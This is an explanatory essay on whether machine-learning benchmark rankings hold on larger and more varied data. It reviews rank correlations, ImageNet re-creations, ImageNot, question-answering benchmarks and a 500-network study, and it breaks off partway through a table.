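# Do benchmark rankings hold on larger and more varied data?

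## What a benchmark ranking is, and three ways a benchmark can be small

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial-intelligence models. A model is a computer program that has learned from examples to turn an input (a photograph, a question) into an output (a label, an answer). A test item is one input, usually paired with the answer that counts as correct. Researchers run each model on the items and use the scoring rule to turn its answers into a number, and the benchmark ranking is the order of the models by that number.

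Developers use rankings to decide which training methods to keep, and customers use them to decide which model to buy. Both groups assume that the order would be much the same if the benchmark had more items or more varied ones, or if the models had been trained on more data. This assumption is only sometimes true.

### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into four components: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The learning problem is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in each image. Model builders train a model on the training set, measure the share of evaluation images it identifies correctly, and enter that score on the leaderboard. Current methods reach about 99.87%,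 which leaves almost no room to tell good models apart.

The score is meaningful only because the training and test data are separate. A program that had stored every training image with its label would score perfectly on those images but might be useless on the next one. Testing on held-out items, which the builders keep out of training, exposes such a program. Builders are otherwise free to train as they like. Moritz Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that "anything goes on the training set." Freiesleben and Zezulka write that the format became standard in the late 1980s through DARPA, the American defence research agency. AI researchers had long promised the agency quick solutions to translation and object recognition, and its staff needed a way to measure progress.

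Benchmarks for today's language models often have no common training set. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and each company trains its model on whatever text it has gathered, much of it from the web.

A model's error on the items in a benchmark is called its empirical error. It is an estimate of the model's expected error, which is the average error the model would make over an endless supply of items of the same kind. Nobody can observe expected error directly, so a ranking by benchmark score is a guess at the ranking by expected error on that kind of item.

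### Trained models and learning methods

The question "is A better than B?" has two meanings. A and B may be trained models, which people run without further training, or learning methods (architectures or training procedures), which people use to train a new model on each dataset.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, explained the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it into the machine, so it needs to know how well that one classifier will do on future cells. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter will never see most of the filters its product creates, because the program keeps learning from the messages that each user flags. That company has to pick the learning procedure that usually produces good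 filters.

The distinction has a simple mathematical form, which Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, set out in full. In a lightly simplified notation, with D for the source of the data:

R(h, D) = the average error of trained model h on new items from D

R(P, D, n) = the average of R(h, D) over all the models h that method P might produce from n training examples

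In the lower line, n is the amount of training data. A trained model has one expected error on a given kind of data, but a learning method's expected error depends on n, so "method A beats method B" is incomplete without saying how much data the two had. The lower line also averages over the training examples the method happened to get, its random starting values, and the settings its builders happened to try. Bouthillier and colleagues varied such factors one at a time on five tasks. Redrawing the data changed the scores most, and changing the random starting values generally caused less than half as much variance. When a customer buys a ready-made model, all these factors are already fixed, and only the choice of test data can vary.

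The two questions can have opposite answers, because a company may get the stronger model by training the weaker method on far better data. Language-model leaderboards compare trained models, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether the top model ranked first because of its architecture, its training text or training on similar questions.

### Few items, little training data, little diversity

"Small" is just as ambiguous, and the remedy for a small benchmark depends on what it is short of.

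A benchmark with few test items can misrank models by chance. Dietterich points out that one classifier may outperform another on a particular draw of test data even though the two would do equally well on the whole population, and that this problem is pressing when test sets are small. Such errors favour neither classifier on average over many draws, and they shrink as the builders add items.

A benchmark can also have too little training data, which matters only for comparing learning methods, since nobody retrains a finished model. Part of the problem is again chance, because results from a small training set depend heavily on which examples it contains. Some methods are very sensitive to this. Dietterich singles out decision trees, where adding or deleting a few data points may change the resulting classifier a lot. The problem is common enough that 33 of the 161 papers counted in *A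 Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) deal with how to compare and benchmark methods despite it. Training repeatedly on fresh samples averages out the effects of chance.

Repetition does not, however, correct a systematic error that comes with the same shortage of examples. The method that does best with 500 examples may not do best with 500,000. Dietterich's tests rest on the assumption that the relative difference between two algorithms changes slowly with the size of the training set. That assumption is mild when an experimenter trains on 90% of a sample to estimate how the algorithms would compare if trained on all of it, but it is much stronger when the training set grows a thousandfold.

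Finally, diversity is the variety of classes, sources, conditions and tasks in a dataset, and it has little to do with the number of items. CIFAR-10, an image benchmark that appears in more than 15,000 papers, has ten classes, including frogs, trucks and ships. The ImageNet challenge has 1,000 classes, but 90 of them are dog breeds, included to make the task harder. Low diversity causes systematic error. If a benchmark contains many dogs, a model that happens to be good at recognizing dogs will have an advantage every time. Adding another 100,000 dog photographs would reduce random error but not this advantage, so people would become more confident in a ranking that is right for dogs but possibly wrong for everything else.

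### Scores and order

A benchmark result can carry over to new data in two senses. The scores may transfer, so that a model that gets 90% on the benchmark gets about 90% on the new data, or the order of the models may transfer, so that the better model on the benchmark is also better on the new data. People choosing between models often need only the order, but deciding whether a model is good enough to use at all requires the scores.

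This example uses five invented models, A to E, that name the animal in a photograph. The narrow benchmark contains daylight photographs of ten common pets and farm animals. The fresh test set contains new photographs collected in the same way. The broad dataset has 300 species, from many countries and in all kinds of light. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Narrow benchmark | Fresh test set, same recipe | Broad dataset |
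|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 80 | 68 |
| B | 90 | 77 | 71 |
| C | 85 | 71 | 62 |
| D | 79 | 64 | 55 |
| E | 70 | 52 | 41 |

Every model loses at least 12 points on the fresh test set, so a promise of 92% accuracy would not hold. The order, A to E, is unchanged. Freiesleben and Zezulka report a similar result for a well-known re-creation of ImageNet, where models did 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranks.

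On the broad dataset the scores fall further, and A and B now change places, which is called a ranking reversal. Two models swap when the leader loses more points than the follower and the difference exceeds the original lead, regardless of how far the scores fall overall. A led B by 2 points, then lost 24 while B lost 19, a difference of 5. Model C lost 23 points, almost as many as A, but kept its rank because its neighbours' scores were far enough from its own. Models with close scores therefore swap most easily, and can do so even when the scores hardly change.

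### Measuring how far two rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from -1 (one is the reverse of the other) to 1 (they are identical). Two versions are common.

Kendall's tau counts pairs. With n models there are n(n - 1)/2 pairs, and a pair is discordant if the two datasets put its members in opposite orders. If S is the number of discordant pairs and no models tie,

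tau = 1 - 2S / [n(n - 1)/2]

Five models, A to E, make ten pairs. Only A and B swap order between the narrow benchmark and the broad dataset, so S = 1 and tau = 1 - 2/10 = 0.8. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, which here is 90%. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) call this share "decision accuracy" in *Signal and Noise* and use it to check how often pairs of small models rank in the same order as large models trained on the same data.

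Spearman's rho works with the distance each model moves. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and again nobody ties,

rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² - 1)]

A and B each move by one place and the others don't move, so the sum is 2 and rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9. Because rho squares the distances, one long move lowers it more than several short ones. If A had dropped to third place behind B and C, tau would be 0.6 and rho 0.7. If A had swapped with B and D with E, tau would also be 0.6, but rho would be 0.8.

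The agreement in the table is good by the usual standards. *Benchmark^2* (2026), which grades benchmarks by their average tau with others in the same field, counts anything above 0.7 as high consistency. But the narrow benchmark ranks A first, and a customer who chose A would get 68% on varied photographs instead of the 71% B would have given. If D and E had swapped places instead of A and B, the customer would have chosen correctly, but tau and rho would have been the same, because neither gives extra weight to the top of the table, where most people look.

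When a benchmark ranks more models, its winner can fall further without much effect on the rank correlation. If a benchmark ranks twenty models and its winner finishes tenth on broader data while the other models keep their order, only 9 of the 190 pairs change order. Tau is then about 0.91 and rho about 0.93.

Real rankings show milder versions of this. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company, compared the benchmark order of 12 models with their order on real changes and found a rho of 0.92. The same five models led both lists, but the benchmark's second-place model came fifth on the real changes. Scores on the real changes were close, with the models in fourth to eighth place all around -1 and within 0.2 of one another. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compared lightweight and full-sized tests of document search and found a rho of 0.973 and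 a largest shift of three places.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) object in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* that a correlation such as 0.74 does not identify which comparisons went wrong. By the formula above, a tau of 0.74 means that 13% of the pairs are discordant. Tau is the same whether the models in those pairs are nearly equal, so that the reversals matter little, or further apart, so that a user may end up with a much worse model.

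Low values of tau also need care when few models are compared. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, compared its ranking of five models with those of four other benchmarks. Tau was 0.60 against LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes, and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00 against the other three. The study treats these figures as descriptive only, which is right because five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those give a tau of 0.6 or more against any fixed ranking, so chance alone would produce such a figure about 12% of the time.

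A low tau also doesn't prove that the data caused the disagreement. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks on which models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. The benchmarks ranked the same ten models very differently, with a tau-b (a variant that allows for ties) of only 0.29, and the disagreement was associated with different rules for extracting and scoring the answers. Rankings can also differ because of how closely the scores are spaced. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 models by how well they judge other models' answers, and one model came fifth on one benchmark and nineteenth on another. Scores on the first benchmark spanned only 13.5 percentage points, so a small difference in score could move a model several ranks, while scores on the second spanned 60.4. The two benchmarks also tested different things, one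 agreement with people's preferences and the other objective correctness.

### Three views

Researchers disagree about how far to trust a benchmark's ranking on other data. One view is that rankings mostly transfer, so a model that is better on one benchmark is nearly always better on the next, even though scores vary between datasets. Another is that rankings depend on the dataset, so changing its classes, sources or conditions can put a different model on top. A third view is that a ranking is reliable only for a stated claim, and whoever makes the claim must name the conditions under which the ranking transfers and give evidence that they hold.

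## The case that rankings transfer

The fullest defence of benchmark rankings comes from Moritz Hardt, the Max Planck researcher quoted earlier on training sets, and his colleagues. Hardt notes that statisticians advise researchers to keep a test set locked away, because its scores become less trustworthy once people use them to decide which model to build next. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets online, where popular ones have drawn millions of downloads and evaluations. Hardt grants most of the critics' points: models exploit quirks of the data, and their scores give a skewed picture of what they can do. Yet a decade of competition on ImageNet produced models that were plainly better at recognizing images, so the benchmark must have been useful.

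In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, although accuracy figures don't, even when the datasets are similar. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks."

Model builders relied on rankings transferring between datasets long before anyone checked whether they did. They often tried out new architectures on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny, and scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet. If architectures had ranked very differently on the two datasets, builders would have thrown away good designs and wasted computing time on bad ones. Hardt reports that later comparisons found the two rankings largely agreed.

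### New images collected in the same way

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps that had produced the old ones. For CIFAR-10, they took new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection used for the original dataset, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Because paid students had labelled the original images, two graduate students among the authors labelled the new ones. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs that Flickr users had uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then picked out the pictures that showed a given class from grids of 48. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

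Recht and colleagues then ran a decade's worth of existing models on the old and new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. The models' order hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both the old and new ImageNet images. The old leader fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but their scores were nearly the same, at 82.9% and 82.5% on the old images and 72.2% each on the new ones.

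The old accuracy of a model predicted its new accuracy well. In percentages, the best-fitting lines were

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy - 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy - 20.2

Both slopes are greater than 1, so a lead of one point on the old images became a lead of more than one point on the new ones.

The slopes also help to explain the lower scores. Chance is too small to explain them, since a test set of 10,000 images gives a margin of error of at most about one point. Later models gained more on new images than on old ones, which suggests that the drop didn't come from researchers tuning their models to the old test images. If it had, the later models should have gained less on new images, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out a penalty of the same size for every model, which would lower the scores without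 changing the ranking.

The researchers concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. To test how much image choice matters, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, varying the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who had picked an image as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original when the average selection frequency was 0.73, 3.2 points below it at 0.85, and 2.1 points above it at 0.93. This range of about 14 points is similar to the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the standard type for images at the time) developed after AlexNet. In all three versions, models' accuracy on the new images still rose in a nearly straight line with their accuracy on the original test set.

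This explanation is incomplete, because the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the version on which the models scored 11.8 points lower should have been no harder by this measure. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) mentions an objection from Engstrom and colleagues to using estimated selection frequencies in place of true ones. With only about ten workers per image, some pictures look clearer than they are because the workers who saw them happened to agree. But this dispute is about how far the scores really fell and does not affect the finding about the models' order.

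Recht and colleagues also offered a simple mathematical model of how scores can fall while the order stays the same. They called it an illustration and warned against taking it as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty t and each model a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s - t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

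accuracy = Φ((s - μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Suppose two models have skills of 1.5 and 1.0. On a test set with μ = 0 and σ = 1, they score about 86% and 76%. If the mean difficulty rises to 0.5, they score about 76% and 64%. The better model stays ahead and loses fewer points, as in the real data. No change in μ or σ can reverse the order, because Φ always rises with s.

That guarantee depends on describing each model's skill and each image's difficulty with a single number. If one model is better at dogs and another at trucks, no single number describes the skill of either, and a test set with more trucks can reverse their order. The case for transfer is strongest where models that do well on one kind of image also do well on others, and experiments on less similar data can show how often that happens.

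### More variety within each class

Shirali and Hardt used ImageNet's classes but chose the pictures differently. They searched LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned images from the web, and accepted an image if its caption contained the name of a class and was close in meaning to the class's name and dictionary definition. Nobody looked at the pictures to decide which to keep. Their dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

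In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were clearly more varied than ImageNet's. Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to ImageNet's annotators, who saw each picture before accepting it and so could favour typical examples. A caption contains much less information than the picture, so selecting by caption preserves more of the natural variety.

Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 points on LAIONet, and they did poorly in the classes where LAIONet was more varied. The images were apparently no harder in themselves, because CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions, differed by only 2 points between the datasets. (CLIP may have had an advantage here, since Shirali and Hardt also used it to compare the captions.)

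Freiesleben and Zezulka count LAIONet among the datasets where scores fell but rankings remained stable. LAIONet is weaker evidence about order than the rebuilt test sets, because Shirali and Hardt set out to explain the lower scores and plotted accuracies, but did not focus on the ranking. The losses varied by up to 7 points between models. Most of the highly accurate models lost at least 10 points, and those first trained on a larger version of ImageNet lost slightly less. Such uneven losses can change the order of models that started a point or two apart, even if the broad order holds.

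### The same architectures on other tasks

The models in these tests had all learned from the original training images. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) asked whether architectures that do well on ImageNet also do well when adapted to other tasks. They tested 16 convolutional networks on 12 image datasets, including sets of food, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes. The training sets had between 2,040 and 75,750 images.

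They used each network in three ways. In the first, they froze the ImageNet-trained network and trained a simple classifier on its output. In the second, called fine-tuning, they continued to train the whole network on the new images. In the third, they trained the same architecture from random starting values instead of the ImageNet-trained ones.

They measured agreement with Pearson's r, which also runs from -1 to 1 but describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. They first converted accuracies to log odds, a scale on which 98% to 99% is a larger step than 50% to 51%. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 for frozen networks, 0.96 after fine-tuning and 0.55 for training from scratch.

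The first two figures are impressive because the networks had similar ImageNet accuracies, between 71.6% and 80.8%. But each figure compares ImageNet accuracy with an average over 12 datasets. A network's good results on flowers could offset unusually bad results on aircraft, so someone who needs a model for aircraft can't rely on the average.

When networks were trained from scratch, the correlation between an architecture's performance on ImageNet and on a new dataset depended on the amount of training data. It was 0.86 on the five larger datasets. On the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images it was only 0.29, too low to distinguish from chance with so few networks, so ImageNet rank was a poor guide there.

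Kornblith and colleagues also found that the high correlation for frozen networks held across architectures only when they trained all the networks on ImageNet in the same way. When they used the publicly released versions, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. A handful of training settings caused the difference, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on the new tasks was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. The settings mattered much less when the networks were fine-tuned.

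### A deliberately different ImageNet

All these studies kept some link to ImageNet, through its classes, its sources or the networks trained on it. The small datasets that Kornblith and colleagues used were also long-standing benchmarks, which designers of network architectures may have had in mind. To try to remove these links, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset of ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, and made it as different from ImageNet as they could in other respects.

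Salaudeen and Hardt started from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion image-text pairs, and WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into a tree of meanings. They removed every noun that belonged to an ImageNet class or had too few images. They then used RoBERTa, a language model not trained on ImageNet or any other images, to choose images whose captions matched the definition of the class. The remaining classes include "cleats" and "batter". Nobody checked the labels, so many more of them are wrong than in ImageNet. A network trained to tell whether a picture came from ImageNet or the new dataset was right 97% of the time.

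They then trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, from worst to best: AlexNet, VGG 19, MobileNet V3 Large, DenseNet 161, Inception V3, ResNet 152, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt Large and EfficientNet V2 Large.

The experimenters knew which ranking they hoped to find, so they could have kept tuning a network until it ranked where they wanted. They guarded against this by fixing the tuning rules in advance. Every architecture started from its ImageNet settings and got the same number of tuning runs. They would widen the range of settings only if a network failed to train, and then they would widen it for all architectures.

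The networks ranked in the same order on both datasets, and their relative improvements were also similar. From AlexNet to EfficientNet, accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, a relative gain of roughly half on each. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each network's accuracy by AlexNet's, the results for the two datasets followed a line with a slope of 1.01 (r = 0.99). They infer that the field would have adopted the same architectures if its main benchmark in the 2010s had been ImageNot instead of ImageNet.

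The result is weaker evidence than the odds of a random shuffle reproducing an order of nine (1 in 362,880) imply. Few people would have expected AlexNet to beat a network designed nearly ten years later on any large image dataset. The informative pairs are those that perform similarly, and there are only a few. Salaudeen and Hardt name EfficientNet and ConvNeXt as one such pair and ResNet and DenseNet as another. Inception ranks between ResNet and DenseNet, so it must be close to both.

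The ImageNot paper reports repeated training runs for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNot. On CIFAR-10, most of the best networks had overlapping error bars when trained from scratch, although the average order still agreed with ImageNet's. When the test images were blurred, cropped or otherwise altered, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet on both datasets, and MobileNet did slightly better than expected on ImageNet. The identical rankings therefore come from one set of results for nine networks. Training the networks again could well swap two neighbours in the ranking, but that would only slightly weaken the broader claim.

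ImageNet and ImageNot both consist of web images sorted by English nouns, and 23% of the parent categories in their WordNet trees overlap. ImageNot is strong evidence that ImageNet's ranking of models didn't depend on its particular classes and careful labels, but it provides little evidence about whether the ranking would hold on medical scans or satellite images.

### Why wrong labels need not spoil the order

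A dataset with many wrong labels can still rank models correctly. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, and ignore the rare cases where a model's mistake happens to match a wrong label. A model that is right 80% of the time will then score 72%, and one that is right 70% of the time will score 63%. The lead shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the ranking stays the same. Close models become slightly harder to separate, so a noisy benchmark needs more items, but these are cheaper to collect if nobody has to check them.

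According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group proved that if annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label per item, so labeling a new item is more useful than labeling an old one again.

The arithmetic works because the errors affect every model equally. Real labelling errors can affect some models more than others, particularly when the models are so good that much of the difference between them comes from doubtful cases. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), by Lucas Beyer and colleagues, compared accuracy on the original labels with accuracy on a corrected set that allows several labels per image. The two measures had a strong linear relationship among the less accurate half of the models, but a weaker one among the better models. Beyer and colleagues suggested that the original labels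 might be nearing the end of their usefulness.

### Question answering

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) provide evidence from outside image recognition in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*. They studied systems that answer a question about a passage by copying the right words from it. They trained and tested 20 learning methods from 2016 to 2020 separately on each of 32 benchmarks. They introduced the term "concurrence" for the correlation between the methods' scores on two benchmarks. They counted a Kendall's tau above 0.8 as high, but warned that one number is rarely conclusive.

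The reference point was SQuAD, a popular benchmark with 87,599 training questions that online workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The table shows how closely SQuAD agrees with some of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark compared with SQuAD | What it contains | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Short questions about Wikipedia sentences | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require combining facts | 0.92 |
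| NewsQA | Questions by people who saw only a summary of the article | 0.87 |
| NaturalQuestions | Queries from search logs | 0.84 |
| DROP | Questions that require arithmetic | 0.77 |
| SQuAD, 20,000 training examples | A random subset | 0.94 |
| SQuAD, 1,000 training examples | A random subset | 0.77 |
| Children's Book Test | Automatically made fill-in-the-blank questions | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| LAMBADA | Automatically made fill-in-the-blank questions | 0.85 |
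| CNN | Fill-in-the-blank questions about news | 0.82 |
| ReCoRD | Fill-in-the-blank questions, filtered for difficulty | 0.79 |

The lowest agreement among the human-written benchmarks was 0.69, between NaturalQuestions and DROP, which means that about 29 of the 190 pairs changed order.

Half of the approaches used pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general text. On SQuAD, the best approach without pretraining got 73.0% of answers exactly right, while the worst with pretraining got 81.5%. A benchmark that ranked every pretrained approach above the others, but ordered the approaches within each group at random, would therefore agree with SQuAD at a tau of about 0.53 on average. The figures in the table are well above that, and Liu and colleagues also found high agreement among the human-written benchmarks within each group.

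The reduced versions of SQuAD are the most direct evidence here that a small dataset can stand in for a larger one. Cutting the training set by more than three-quarters, to 20,000 examples, hardly changed the ranking of approaches. With 1,000 examples, the ranking agreed visibly less with the one from the full training set. Liu and colleagues kept the test set at about 10,000 questions throughout to compare the approaches precisely, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller test set would preserve the ranking.

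They then looked for benchmarks whose rankings disagreed with SQuAD's. One was bAbI, a set of artificial tasks generated from a simulated toy world, on which most approaches scored either nearly perfectly or close to chance. Another was ReCoRD, whose creators had removed every question that one strong model without pretraining could answer. As a result, its ranking of weaker approaches differed from SQuAD's, though its ranking of stronger ones was similar.

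Two benchmarks built for the study showed that a useful test needs little natural language. FuzzySyntheticQA has passages of randomly chosen words, and its questions are scrambled fragments of the passage with one word missing. A system can solve them by matching similar words. Its ranking of the approaches without pretraining was similar to SQuAD's, but pretraining, the largest advance of the period, brought no improvement on it. Replacing the random words with real Wikipedia passages didn't help, with a tau of -0.19 among pretrained approaches.

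The second benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, combines facts from the database Wikidata in a form such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". Answering its questions requires matching different names for the same thing, or using the fact that NASA is a space agency. Its ranking agreed closely with SQuAD's for both groups. Liu and colleagues concluded that an artificial benchmark can reproduce the ranking of a natural one if it requires the same abilities, even if its text looks strange.

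### Limits of the evidence

Freiesleben and Zezulka reviewed much of the image research and concluded, much as Hardt did, that claims about how ImageNet ranks models are considerably better supported than claims about how accurate the models will be on other data. But the studies cover a rather favourable set of comparisons.

The studies that rebuilt test sets covered dozens of models, but the others compared few designs: nine architectures in ImageNot, 16 in Kornblith and colleagues' study and 20 approaches in question answering. These designs were not chosen at random. Salaudeen and Hardt picked influential architectures, judging influence by presence in public software libraries, where architectures that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to end up. The approaches that Liu and colleagues compared had all been tested on SQuAD by their inventors, and the experiments reused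 the SQuAD training settings along with five random alternatives, which may have favoured some approaches over others. Studies of famous designs can show that the field's main advances were real, but they are less informative about the hundreds of minor variants that a research team might be choosing between.

Many of the gaps between models were also wide. The nine ImageNot architectures span 28 points on ImageNet, whereas someone choosing between current models may be comparing two that are one point apart. The best reply to this objection is that Kornblith and colleagues' networks were closer together and still kept their order on average, but that result applies only to networks first trained on ImageNet.

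Size is the least tested of the three. Salaudeen and Hardt deliberately matched ImageNet's scale, and they suggest that scale and diversity may be what made ImageNet a good benchmark. Their work doesn't show whether rankings transfer from a benchmark that has neither. Agreement was good for CIFAR-10 and the 20,000-example version of SQuAD, but both are still fairly large. It weakened with 1,000 SQuAD examples and on the small image datasets.

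Other researchers have found clear exceptions. Tuggener and colleagues report image datasets where model performance correlates negatively with performance on ImageNet, and gains on ImageNet have not consistently carried over to practical image datasets. Hardt doesn't extend his claim to today's language-model benchmarks, whose rankings often contradict one another. Many of them combine scores from different tasks, and he notes that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the models at the top.

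## The case that rankings change with the classes and variety of the data

The image studies that support the view that rankings transfer mostly compared well-known architectures, and ImageNot, the most independent of their datasets, has 1,000 classes, like ImageNet. Researchers who think rankings depend on the dataset have compared larger and less selective sets of architectures, on datasets with as few as two classes. They find much weaker agreement between rankings, and in a few cases a partly reversed order.

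### Five hundred networks on nine datasets

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, asked whether an architecture that does well on ImageNet also does well on other kinds of pictures, such as medical images. They drew 500 convolutional networks at random from a broad family of designs. Each network processes an image in four stages, each a row of identical blocks. The networks differed in depth (the number of blocks), width (the number of features each block computes) and two finer settings of the blocks. They kept only networks that needed about 360 to 400 million arithmetic operations, so no network could rank higher just by computing more.

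They trained all 500 from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets, using the same plain recipe and varying only the number of passes through the data. The table gives Spearman's rho between the networks' ranking on each dataset and their ranking on ImageNet. The last column instead uses a version of ImageNet cut down to a similar number of classes, as explained below.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Images | Rho with ImageNet | Rho with cut-down ImageNet |
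|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | Museum specimens of beetles | 291 | 63,000 | 0.967 | 0.950 |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 7 | 10,000 | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| MLC2008 | Coral reefs | 9 | 43,000 | 0.476 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny photographs of objects | 100 | 60,000 | 0.476 | 0.595 |
| Concrete | Cracked or intact concrete | 2 | 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny photographs of objects | 10 | 60,000 | -0.104 | 0.450 |
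| Natural | Natural scenes | 6 | 25,000 | -0.380 | 0.186 |
| Powerline | Views with or without power lines | 2 | 8,000 | -0.436 | 0.294 |

ImageNet scores predicted the best networks very well for beetles and fairly well for skin lesions and coral. The result for Concrete means little, because all the networks had error rates between 0 and 0.5%, leaving almost no differences to rank. On Powerline and Natural, the networks that did well on ImageNet tended to do badly. With 500 networks, chance alone would rarely produce a rho above 0.09 or below -0.09, so it is unlikely to explain these two results. The rho for CIFAR-10 is only just outside that range. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that, for all three datasets, choosing an architecture by its ImageNet score is worse than choosing at random, but for CIFAR-10 it would be safer to say "no better than random".

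Poor training might have produced these results, since error rates on CIFAR-10 ran from about 18% to 40%, while good networks of a similar type reach 5% or 6%. Tuggener and colleagues therefore trained all 500 networks on CIFAR-10 again, once for over six times as long and once with an input layer designed for tiny images. In both cases the best error rates dropped below 10%, and the correlation with ImageNet fell slightly further.

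They also trained two middling networks 250 times each on CIFAR-10. The two sets of error rates hardly overlapped, so the random starting values mattered much less than the architecture. But these two networks were 2.6 points apart, and half of the 500 networks lay within a band of about 4 points, so retraining would have changed the order of many networks with similar error rates. Such changes weaken a correlation but don't make it negative.

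The effect is much harder to see in networks already trained on ImageNet. When Tuggener and colleagues started from ImageNet-trained networks instead of random weights, error rates on Natural and Powerline fell drastically and the correlation with ImageNet rose. Kornblith and colleagues saw the same contrast on their small datasets. Many practitioners fine-tune, so the choice of architecture may matter less for them than the 500-network experiment implies.

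### Cutting ImageNet down to fewer classes

Insects, the dataset whose ranking agreed best with ImageNet's, also has the most classes after ImageNet. To test whether the number of classes was responsible, Tuggener and colleagues deleted classes from ImageNet at random until 100, 10, 5 or 2 remained, and trained all 500 networks on each version. The ranking on 100 classes was almost the same as on the full 1,000. Agreement weakened at 10 and 5 classes, and at 2 classes the ranking had almost no relation to the original.

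They then compared each of the other datasets with the version of ImageNet closest to it in number of classes. The average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.507. The correlations for Powerline and Natural went from clearly negative to weakly positive, and only the one for Insects, which was already almost perfect, didn't rise.

Deleting classes also deletes images, so a shortage of training data might have caused the change. Tuggener and colleagues checked this with a version of ImageNet that kept all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each, which made it about as small as the ten-class version. Its ranking was slightly closer to those on CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline than the full ImageNet ranking was, but the ten-class ranking was far closer. Most of the change therefore comes from the number of classes, and a small part from the number of images.

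This control covered only the training images. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a two-class version has about 100, and each image counts for about one percentage point of accuracy. Scores that coarse would scramble the order of 500 similar networks even if the number of classes made no difference, so some of the drop in agreement with the full ImageNet probably comes from measurement noise. But noise doesn't explain why the small versions agree better with Powerline and CIFAR-10 than the full ImageNet does.

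Tuggener and colleagues also made only one random selection of classes for each size. With only two, the results depend heavily on whether the classes are two breeds of dog or a dog and a truck, and a single selection can't separate the effect of which classes were chosen from the effect of how many there were.

Cutting ImageNet from 1,000 classes to 100 had little effect on the ranking of 500 architectures, which is encouraging for builders of small benchmarks. The ranking began to change substantially somewhere between 100 classes and 10, a range that includes many practical image datasets.

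### Why the number of classes matters

Tuggener and colleagues traced the changes to depth and width. The next table shows how strongly each correlated with the error rate. A negative number means that deeper or wider networks tended to make fewer errors.

| Classes kept from ImageNet | Depth and error | Width and error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | -0.205 | -0.511 |
| 100 | -0.022 | -0.558 |
| 10 | 0.249 | -0.457 |
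| 5 | 0.510 | -0.338 |
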